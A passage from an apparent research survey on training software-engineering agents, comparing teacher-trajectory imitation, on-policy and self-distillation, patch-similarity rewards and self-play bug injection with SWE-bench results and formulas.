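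Far more teacher data can improve the same base model much more. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher to produce about 300,000 trajectories without running any code and 13,000 with code execution. The resulting 32B model, with the same base model and scaffold as Pan and colleagues' agent, solved 62.2% of Verified, according to a comparison in *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026).

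Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages from two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Training on them raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 51.6% to 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 28.4% to 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The two Verified scores come from different scaffolds, but the gain was about the same, from 50.0% to 60.2%, when the researchers used the same scaffold for both. Training on part of the data raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 56.0%.

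### Does the best agent make the best teacher?

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on the same tasks, which they built from Stack Overflow questions. They trained students on about 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Turns per trajectory | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
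|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The weakest of the four agents was the best teacher, and the strongest was the worst. The researchers attribute this to how often a teacher inspects a file or directory before acting on it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 13.4% of its actions and Claude Opus 4.6 for 2.5%. A very capable agent can often guess what a file contains, but a student that copies its habit of editing without inspecting first may guess wrong.

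Further tests support this explanation. Excluding DeepSeek's inspection turns from the training loss cut the larger student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%. That also removed a lot of training text, so the researchers ran a second test with fewer turns excluded. The student scored 17.2% when they excluded relevant inspections and 19.1% when they excluded the same number of random turns. Longer trajectories alone didn't help, since training on DeepSeek's longest successes on a set of hard tasks worked slightly less well than training on its shortest.

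This doesn't show that an agent can learn from a weaker model, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was still much stronger than its students. The larger student scored only about 3.5% before training.

A student can also copy a habit that works only for its teacher. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that o3-mini often reasons in one turn and calls a tool in the next. A student trained on o3-mini's successful trajectories learned to produce turns with only reasoning and never called a tool. *Hybrid-Gym* fixed this by joining each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it.

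### Useful steps in failed attempts

Teachers fail too, especially on hard tasks, and filtering discards those attempts. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to recover the useful parts. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from an existing teacher dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a critic, labelling each step of the failed ones as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training skipped the harmful steps but left them in the context, much as Golubev and colleagues had done with formatting errors. The student was again Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

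| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes and unmasked failures | 28.5% |
| Successes and masked failures | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, both masked | 29.4% |

With masking, adding the failures helped slightly instead of hurting. The gain over ordinary filtering, which keeps only the successes, was just 1.3 points, and the researchers found that retraining on the same data with a different random seed changes the score by about 1.1 points on average. With seven attempts per task, the two agents each solved 45.8% of the tasks at least once. The critic was also unreliable, catching only 28% of the harmful steps among the 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand. Its mistakes might explain why masking the successes as well lowered the score. The method is cheap, since labelling 5,000 trajectories cost $660.

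Ahmad and colleagues, by contrast, did better by keeping failures without any masking. Training on all their trajectories rather than only the successful ones raised the score on Verified from 57.7% to 59.8%. About 65,000 of the trajectories had passed the tests, and the full set was roughly three times as large. The researchers had removed attempts that ran out of turns, left the code unchanged or repeatedly misused tools, so the remaining failures were probably mostly competent work. Yang and colleagues found that training on just 2,500 failed trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 brought their larger student to 16.1%, though the smaller one reached only 3.5%. A capable enough student can evidently learn good habits even from a trajectory that ends in a wrong answer.

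### Corrections inside the student's own attempts

A student that searches the wrong directory early may soon face a history unlike any in its teacher's trajectories. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch by comparing the students' histories with their teacher's at each turn. The gap grew sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept widening, even though the students had trained on the teacher's trajectories.

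To fix this, the researchers let the student start a task and had the teacher take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the teacher then found and fixed. The researchers kept only attempts that passed the tests and trained only on the teacher's turns.

The 32B student scored 31.2% on Verified after earlier training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. Training it on another 3,000 ordinary trajectories from Claude raised the score to 36.0%, while training it instead on 961 corrected trajectories and 2,000 ordinary ones raised it to 40.0%. The difference is 20 tasks out of 500, which is probably not due to chance. Corrected trajectories also helped more in experiments with a 7B student.

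Training on the student's turns as well removed almost all of the gain, leaving a score of 31.8%. Training only on the student's own successful attempts severely lowered its score, as in Pan and colleagues' OpenHands experiment. Lauffer and colleagues had already removed attempts with obvious loops, so copied loops can't fully explain such drops.

### A score for every token

On-policy distillation goes further by giving the student feedback throughout its own attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a simple version:

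1. The student attempts a task, and the training program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes its own probability for each of those tokens, without writing anything itself.
3. Each token gets a weight, which is positive if the teacher found it more likely than the student did and negative if less likely.
4. The program makes tokens with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, and the updated student tries again.

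For a student with probabilities π_θ and a teacher with probabilities π_T, the weight of token y_t is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average of −A_t over tokens the student samples is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, which is zero only when the two agree. Ordinary imitation minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's samples.

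Suppose the student picks option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, while the teacher would use probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each sample of A gets a weight of +0.41 and each sample of B gets −1.39. The average push is 0.24 × (0.41 + 1.39), or 0.43 towards A, compared with zero for unweighted samples.

A test suite returns at most one bit for a 19,000-token trajectory, while the teacher may score thousands of tokens the agent wrote. Most of these scores will be near zero because the two models' predictions are usually similar, but the large ones can show where the attempt went wrong. In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave strongly negative scores to the tokens that began the mistaken approach, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from them. The scores measure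 what the teacher would have written, so they don't establish whether the result is correct.

This feedback can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which started with a model that had already imitated a teacher and scored 55.0% on a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the lab's own test, a model learned by distillation from a copy of itself that had been trained with reinforcement learning. It matched the copy using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had taken. Neither comparison includes the compute used to create the teacher.

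Coding agents have gained less dramatically. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.6-27B as its teacher on 5,000 repository tasks, keeping the student's failed attempts. One version scored only the token that the student chose, and another scored its 128 likeliest tokens at each position:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 35.9% |
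| Imitating all teacher attempts | 54.8% | 34.5% |
| On-policy, chosen token | 61.7% | 37.9% |
| On-policy, 128 likeliest tokens | 60.5% | 39.4% |

Each score is an average of four runs. The imitation baseline is weak because it included the teacher's failures, and imitating only its successes would probably have done better. The researchers also quote a reinforcement learning result of 59.2% on Verified, but don't appear to have matched its tasks and compute. In a variant that used less compute, the teacher scored a fixed set of the original student's attempts once. On a different set of tasks, this reduced compute from 1,024 GPU-hours to 416, and the student still improved on every benchmark.

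### When a stronger teacher makes the student worse

Scoring tokens can fail badly when the two models work differently. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, gave Qwen3.5-9B three different teachers. One was a copy of the student after 124 updates of reinforcement learning. The student had to write a complete program for each of 172 contest problems without using tools, and could earn partial credit:

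| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.10 |
| Copy of the student after reinforcement learning | 14.65 | 13.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34.99 | 3.24 |

The student scores are averages over two or three training runs. With either stronger teacher, the student's median reasoning on the test problems shrank from about 57,000 tokens to less than 4,000. Ma tried to predict such changes from how likely each teacher was to stop reasoning at a given point, but only one of four predictions was right, so the cause remains uncertain. The teacher that gave the highest average probability to the original student's reasoning was the best, both here and in a mathematics experiment.

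He and colleagues used the same student with a 27B teacher from a slightly earlier Qwen release and saw gains. Agents write many short turns between tool outputs, which may make this kind of collapse less likely, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

High scores alone don't make a model a useful teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) paired a 1.5B model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning with a 7B teacher that scored slightly higher. The student lost nearly all its gains, falling to about the same level as when it was taught by an earlier version of itself. They conclude that a teacher needs compatible ways of reasoning and abilities that the student hasn't already acquired. They also found that the teacher's token scores become less reliable later in long attempts, which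 is a particular concern for agents.

The training loss may not reveal a failure. When He and colleagues trained the larger GLM-4.5-Air by scoring only its most likely tokens, it began to repeat itself severely while the loss kept falling. They suspect the model lowered the loss by shifting probability to tokens outside the scored set, where the teacher couldn't correct it. Training on the chosen token alone stayed stable.

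### The teacher's ceiling

A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities can at best become a copy of the teacher. In Ma's experiment, the student recovered 85% of its best teacher's gain. Imitating only the teacher's successes could in theory produce a student better than the teacher, because a perfect imitator would always solve every task that the teacher sometimes solves. Real students usually fall far short of that. Ahmad and colleagues' best agent scored 61.7% on Verified, while its teachers scored 80.2% and 72.0% in a single attempt.

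Reinforcement learning doesn't have this ceiling, because tests can reward a repair that the teacher would never write. But it needs some successes to start from, which imitation can provide. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that on-policy distillation mostly selects among things the student already does, whereas imitation can introduce new ones. The Qwen team trained its smaller models first on larger models' answers and then with feedback on their own answers. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation after pretraining.

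Together AI trained DeepSWE without first having it imitate a stronger model, and that first step doesn't always help. Ma had a student model imitate Qwen3.8-Flash-Next before training on that teacher's token scores, which avoided the earlier collapse but added only 0.84 points on average. Adding rewards from running the programs brought no clear further gain.

A frontier developer can still make a teacher of equal size by training a copy of its model with reinforcement learning. In Ma's experiment, this took about 747 million tokens of training, compared with 35 million for distilling the result into the original model. For a single skill, distillation is pointless because the developer could use the copy, which scored slightly higher. Distillation makes sense for combining several specialist models into one, which He and colleagues describe as a common industrial use. The new ability then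 comes from the tests used to train the specialists.

An older version of a model can also restore skills that the model has lost. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, and the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83% without erasing the new knowledge. However, an older teacher can also undo recent progress, as Li and colleagues' experiment shows.

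A teacher can also guide the student's self-play, as in *SWE-growth* (2026). Even a model weaker than the student can give useful hints if it has seen the answer.

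## Can known solutions take the teacher's place?

Public repositories hold millions of patches that developers have merged. A merged patch shows the result but not which files the developer read, how they reproduced the bug or what they tried first, and those steps are most of what an agent has to learn. Researchers have turned merged patches into hints, shown the patches to a copy of the model that then acts as the teacher, and scored attempts by how closely they resemble the patches. Hints have produced the clearest gains on repository tasks, about seven points for one agent and eight for another.

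### A hint after each failure

STaR's developers had already shown a model the correct answers to questions it failed. Hindsight Hint Distillation, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with filtered cloning, gives away less. One round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks, and tests separate successes from failures.
2. A program shortens each failed attempt, keeping the agent's actions and cutting most of the command output.
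3. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, compares the shortened attempt with the merged patch and writes a hint of at most a few sentences.
4. The agent starts the task again with the hint added to the issue.
5. The researchers fine-tune the agent on its successful attempts, both with and without hints.

One task came from pandas, a Python library for data tables. A user had asked for a way to choose the column labels when comparing two tables, and suggested an argument called `suffixes`. DeepSeek-V3's hint was to call it `result_names` and give it a particular default value. The project's tests presumably use the name in the merged patch, so an agent that followed the user's suggestion would fail even if its code was otherwise correct. Some hints therefore supply details missing from the task description rather than correct the agent's reasoning.

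After three rounds, the agents trained with hints did better than those trained by any other method in the comparison, though they received no hints at test time. The training tasks were all in Python, while SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-72B, Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Verified | Qwen2.5-72B, Multilingual | GLM-4.5-Air, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
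| Before these rounds | 43.0% | 35.2% | – | – |
| Own successes only | 44.0% | 38.0% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 chooses each action | 45.8% | 39.4% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| Hint partway through | 47.2% | 41.0% | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| Hint at the start | 51.2% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

The Qwen agent's gain of 8.2 points is far too large to come from picking the best of three checkpoints. The evidence for starting with the hint is good for Qwen but weak for GLM, where the difference is only one point. The multilingual results are also weak, because the agents trained with hints solved only eight and five more tasks than those trained on their own successes, and a method in which the agent reconsiders its failed attempts also brought Qwen to 21.0%.

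The third row of the table helps to explain why hints work. In that setup, the agent proposed several actions at each step, and DeepSeek-V3, which had seen the merged patch, picked the best one. This produced slightly more successes than hints did on tasks the agent had previously failed, but training on the results produced a worse agent, so extra successes can't be the whole reason hints work. Wang and colleagues argue that having DeepSeek-V3 choose every action pushes an attempt away from what the agent would do by itself, whereas an agent with a hint still writes the whole attempt. But that attempt is on-policy only for an agent that has read the hint. Without the hint, the agent would still be very unlikely to choose `result_names`.

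Both students reached their starting scores by imitating Kimi K2, a stronger agent. They gained the last seven or eight points without one, so only that stage could count as learning without a teacher. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than the Qwen agent on SWE-bench Verified, so copying a better agent can't explain the gain. The competing methods that used an expert could also draw on the same model and patches. Still, a model that is worse at repairing code may be good at explaining a failure once it has seen the answer. A stricter test would start with an agent that had never imitated another model and have it write its own hints.

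### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score every token the student writes. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used the student itself, with the reference solution added to its prompt. The student sees only the problem x and writes an answer ŷ. The teacher scores that answer after seeing both x and the reference solution y*. Training minimises

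$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{n} D\Big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\Big)$$

where p_θ is the student, p_T is the teacher, and D measures how far apart their predictions are. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence worked best. The researchers kept the teacher fixed at the original model and limited how much any single token could contribute, because words of style such as "wait" otherwise dominated the loss.

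The experiments covered only mathematics. Qwen3-8B's average score on three contests rose from 61.8% to 64.8% at its best checkpoint, compared with 64.0% for GRPO. The student wrote one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each.

For code, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human solution with feedback. Its method, SDPO, shows the teacher the error message from a failed attempt and, if the model solved the problem in another attempt, that solution too. In one example, a model asked for all numbers from 1 to n wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and received the feedback "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model gave the end of the range a lower probability and left the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged.

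On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% with only error messages as feedback, 42.6% with only its own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both. SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Does the student learn from the answer?

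Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's training signal is biased with respect to the expected reward. The teacher's probabilities describe what a model would write if it already knew the answer, and a model without the answer may not benefit from imitating them.

*PAST* (2026) proves this with an extreme case. A student writes ten binary digits and succeeds only if they are all the same. It chooses each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds in two out of 1,024 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and predicts that digit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the digits itself. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, as the student already does, so training changes nothing.

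In less extreme cases the student can learn part of what the teacher knows. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, split the loss into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

The first compares the student with the teacher's average prediction over all the reference solutions that could accompany the problem. The second is the mutual information between the next token and the solution R that the teacher saw. Suppose developers facing similar issues choose each of two argument names half the time, and the teacher always predicts the name used in the solution it saw. The student's best prediction is 50% for each name, which leaves a gap of one bit. The student can close that gap only by memorising which name belongs to which issue.

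Updates are harmless on average, but those on individual problems push the model towards such memorisation. In the researchers' experiments, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The trained model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that it had not been given. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports the same behaviour: student models referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only the question.

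A re-test in October 2026 cast doubt on the coding results themselves. Hübotter and colleagues had trained on the same 131 problems that they used for evaluation, holding back only half of each problem's tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, divided the problems into two equal sets and trained on one. The table gives changes in percentage points after 200 steps, averaged over four runs:

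| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the models learned to solve the problems they practised, and their solutions passed tests not used in training, but the models did not get better at other problems. The training set had only about 65 problems, and a larger one might reduce memorisation. Still, models trained with GRPO on the same set learned something general.

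Adhinarta and colleagues also repeated the mathematics experiment without the reference solutions. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and Zhao and colleagues had paired a teacher that reasons with a student that answers directly. With reasoning switched on at test time, Qwen3-8B rose from 63.1% to 65.0% when the teacher saw the right solution, 65.3% when it saw none and 65.1% when it saw the solution to a different problem. With reasoning switched off, the student rose from 19.3% to 33.1%, 44.6% and 33.2% in the same three conditions, but it gained almost nothing when the teacher also answered directly. The student had mostly learned to reason at length when it was supposed to answer directly, and the solutions gave no measurable benefit.

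Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that the method made models that already reason at length perform worse on long reasoning traces. One possible cause is that a teacher that can see the answer may express little doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training can suppress a student's expressions of uncertainty, which could make it less likely to stop and check its work.

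### Showing the teacher less

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes these problems to the kind of information the teacher receives rather than to self-distillation itself. If so, choosing that information better should help, and some evidence from repository tasks supports this.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) divides the known repair into three parts. While the agent searches for the fault, the teacher sees only which files and lines the developers changed. While the agent reproduces the bug, the teacher sees the tests that should fail, and only while the agent edits does it see the patch. Training covers these stages one after another, with GRPO rewarding whole attempts throughout. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which trained on 1,149 issues, and the scores are for SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds:

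| Training | R2E-Gym | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| GRPO | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| GRPO and a teacher that always sees the patch | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| GRPO and a teacher that sees one part at a time | 16.4% | 17.6% |

In R2E-Gym, a teacher that saw the full patch made the agent less careful. The share of attempts in which the agent successfully re-ran its own reproduction script after its last edit fell from 22.6% to 16.2%, but it rose to 30.0% when the teacher received information in stages. Without the patch stage, the agent still reached 14.0%, so most of the gain came without showing the teacher the replacement code.

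The comparison with GRPO is less impressive than it looks, because the GRPO run went badly. By the end, only 36% of the GRPO agent's attempts in R2E-Gym finished within their limits. The whole experiment also used only about 4,500 training attempts, while Golubev and colleagues used more than 100,000 in their reinforcement learning. The staged method may work well for getting a weak agent started, but nobody seems to have tested it on an agent that already solves half of the benchmark.

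*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 ways of choosing and presenting the privileged information on three agent benchmarks. Information that helped the teacher more did not reliably help the student learn more. The useful kinds included more than a correct solution and produced a strong signal at the steps where the student went wrong. Combined with GRPO, good information sped up early learning, but it could become redundant later and encourage overfitting on small datasets.

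Yang, Qin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The test result determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher sets only the size of the change. This removes the bias in direction, because a teacher that knows the answer can't make a failed attempt more likely, but the method needs attempts that pass. They report steadier training and a higher final score than with self-distillation alone, but they tested it on questions about images, not code.

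### Rewarding likeness to the human patch

Known patches can also replace the tests. Getting repositories ready to run their tests is expensive. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided that cost by never running the code during training. They gathered about 11 million merged pull requests from GitHub, leaving out the repositories in SWE-bench, and selected bug reports with good patches from among them. The reward for an answer is

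$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ \text{similarity}(\text{patch},\ \text{merged patch}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A standard Python function computes the similarity between two texts as a score from 0 to 1. The score is roughly twice the number of matching characters divided by the texts' combined length.

This reward gives partial credit, so even when every repair in a group fails, one that edits the right function can score higher than the others. But similarity to the developers' repair is a poor measure of correctness. In the Django username bug, the old pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$` and the developers' repair was `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The two share 10 characters, so their similarity is 20/23, or 0.87. Another correct repair, `^[\w.@+-]+(?!\n)$`, scores only 0.76, which is lower than the unrepaired pattern. The actual reward compares whole patches, so the numbers would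 differ, but it can also rank a wrong repair above a correct one that the developers didn't think of.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 819,000 answers. It received the issue and the full text of the relevant files and wrote its edits in a single answer, so it was not acting as an agent during training.

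The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in February 2025. To reach that score, it wrote 500 patches for each issue, and a program chose one using up to 30 tests that the model had also written. The score is therefore not comparable with DeepSWE's 42.2%, which used one attempt per task. The training also improved the model on five kinds of task outside bug repair, including mathematics, while a version fine-tuned on worked examples built from the same pull requests got worse on average.

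### What the answer adds to more sampling

More sampling helps little on tasks the agent almost never solves. Showing the agent a known patch can reveal the right file or a requirement missing from the issue, and so produce a success where sampling would probably find none. Training can also use the patch to rank failed attempts, as in SWE-RL, and so begin before the agent's first success.

How a known solution is used seems to matter as much as the solution itself. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, GLM-4.6 used merged patches to revise and filter its work, but its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only one point. Wang and colleagues' agents gained more from a short hint than from an expert that guided every action, and *SWE-Ladder*'s agent did better when its teacher saw less of the patch at a time. In these last two experiments, which were more successful, the agent still had to work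 out most of the repair itself, and tests of the finished code determined which attempts were rewarded or kept.

This suggests using only as much of the answer as is needed to make a task solvable, and checking whether the agent could have known what the answer reveals. An agent can learn from a hint to look for an existing function before writing a new one, because that habit will help with other bugs. But if the answer reveals a name the agent had no way of knowing, such as `result_names`, it would be better to correct the issue text than to train the agent to guess the name.

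## Can a model improve on tasks it makes for itself?

An agent learns less and less from a fixed set of tasks as training goes on. In one form of self-play, the model also writes its own tasks, so it can keep adjusting them to be just beyond its current ability. Published results for this kind of training on SWE-bench Verified range from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 10.4. The gains tend to level off after a few rounds. The methods that work on repositories also still rely on human-written code and tests.

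Every task needs a check and at least one solution that passes it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets both from the Python interpreter. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter supplies the output. For example, a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The same model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or writing the program from examples. Trained without any human-written tasks, coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively across tests of mathematics and programming.

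Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out a limit of this approach in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*: a person who practised only with an interpreter could master Python but would never learn what real codebases contain.

### Breaking working code

Their own method, Self-play SWE-RL, starts from real repositories. Unlike the earlier SWE-RL, it doesn't reward likeness to human patches. One task goes through five steps:

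1. The model receives a repository with its dependencies installed, but no issue and no instructions for running tests. It finds tests that pass, then writes one script to run them and another to read the results.
2. It puts a bug into the code and deletes or weakens tests that would catch it.
3. A program checks that the bug is real.
4. The same model starts afresh in the broken repository, without the project's history. Instead of an issue, it sees the test changes from step 2 in reverse, which show what the code should do.
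5. The program restores the original test files, so that the model can't pass by editing them, and runs them on the repair.

The check in step 3 requires the chosen tests to pass on the original code and enough of them to fail once the bug is in. Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. If the bug spans several files, undoing the change to any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which excludes irrelevant edits. A solution always exists, because the original code passes the tests.

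A failed repair can become a new task, in which the model has to fix both the original bug and its own mistake. These second-order bugs resemble developers' accidental errors more than a missing block of code does.

### What the injector earns

The model trains in both roles at once. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for injecting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

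$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -\alpha & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wei, Sun and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically used eight attempts per bug. One success in eight then earns 0.775, four earn 0.1, and none or eight cost 0.8. The reward seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but aiming for those is risky, because all eight attempts will often fail:

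| Chance that one repair succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Injector's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | −0.68 |
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 25% | 10% | +0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | +0.09 |
| 95% | 0% | −0.71 |

The best target is a bug that the model repairs about a quarter of the time. Such bugs also suit methods like GRPO, which need both passes and failures in each group of attempts.

This design made surprisingly little difference. The trained agent was almost as good when the researchers rewarded every bug that passed the checks, whatever its solve rate. They suspect that a single noisy number gives too little information about what makes a bug hard.

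The instructions to the injector made more difference. When asked simply to introduce a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these bugs improved it the least. Removing substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best.

### Self-made bugs against human issues

Wei, Sun and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter version of CWM from before its main reinforcement learning stage. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. They also trained the same model on human-written issues and their tests, with the same repositories and training settings. The self-play agent scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the self-play agent had seen no such descriptions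 during this training, so what it learned carried over to a different kind of task.

A lead at every checkpoint is better evidence than one final score, although the checkpoints aren't independent and the researchers put the typical noise on Verified at about two points. The choice of starting model may also have given self-play an advantage. Meta had already fine-tuned CWM on successful attempts by versions trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have had less left to learn from human-written issues.

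Self-play seems to help partly because the agent keeps making new tasks. An agent that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept making new bugs. Training an agent only to inject bugs lowered its repair scores.

### Turning past failures into new tasks

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's past trajectories to identify its weaknesses, which can't be determined from how often a bug was repaired alone. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads both successful and failed trajectories and summarises recurring patterns as "skills", each with a name, a description, the conditions in which it applies and a list of steps.

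For example, in OAuthLib, a Python library for login protocols, the agent often confused values that look alike in the code, such as a random one-time string and a timestamp. The skill guidance records this weakness, names the relevant files and suggests bugs that exploit it, such as storing two similar web addresses under each other's names. The agent then creates such a bug. Existing tests must fail with the bug and pass again once it is undone.

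The task writer's reward doesn't depend directly on difficulty. Xiao and colleagues compute the direction in which training on a new task would push the model's parameters, g, and the average direction for 100 trusted tasks, G. A valid task earns the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \cos(g, G)$$

The score is 1 if training on the new task would change the model in the same direction as training on the trusted tasks, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. The trusted tasks influence which tasks the model practises on, but the model never trains on them.

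The researchers compared their method with five others, which they adapted and ran themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) originally trained models by having them play zero-sum games, so they turned bug injection and repair into such a game. R-Zero rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts, without running tests. In Socratic-Zero, a 397-billion-parameter teacher designs the tasks. Every method used Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and trained on 12,000 tasks per round:

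| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| *SPIRAL* | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| Socratic-Zero | 45.2% | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| *Socratic-SWE* | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

*Socratic-SWE* gained 7.8 points and *Self-play SWE-RL* gained 4.4. *Absolute Zero* and *SPIRAL* peaked in the second round, with gains of 2.4 and 1.8 points. They later declined by three and two tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance, although both also declined on three other benchmarks. It is safer to conclude that they stopped improving than that they got worse.

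The skills appear to explain most of the lead. Without them, *Socratic-SWE* scored 46.2% after three rounds, slightly below Self-play SWE-RL. With the skills but a reward based only on difficulty, it scored 47.4%. The second model contributed little, since the 9-billion-parameter agent reached 49.8% when it extracted the skills itself.

Researchers rarely tune rival methods as well as their own. Self-play SWE-RL gained 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro in the original experiment, which used up to 512 high-end GPUs and contexts of 131,000 tokens. It gained 3.4 points in Xiao and colleagues' version, which used eight GPUs and contexts of 32,000 tokens. The models also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the ranking of the methods might change at a larger scale.

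### Adding a teacher

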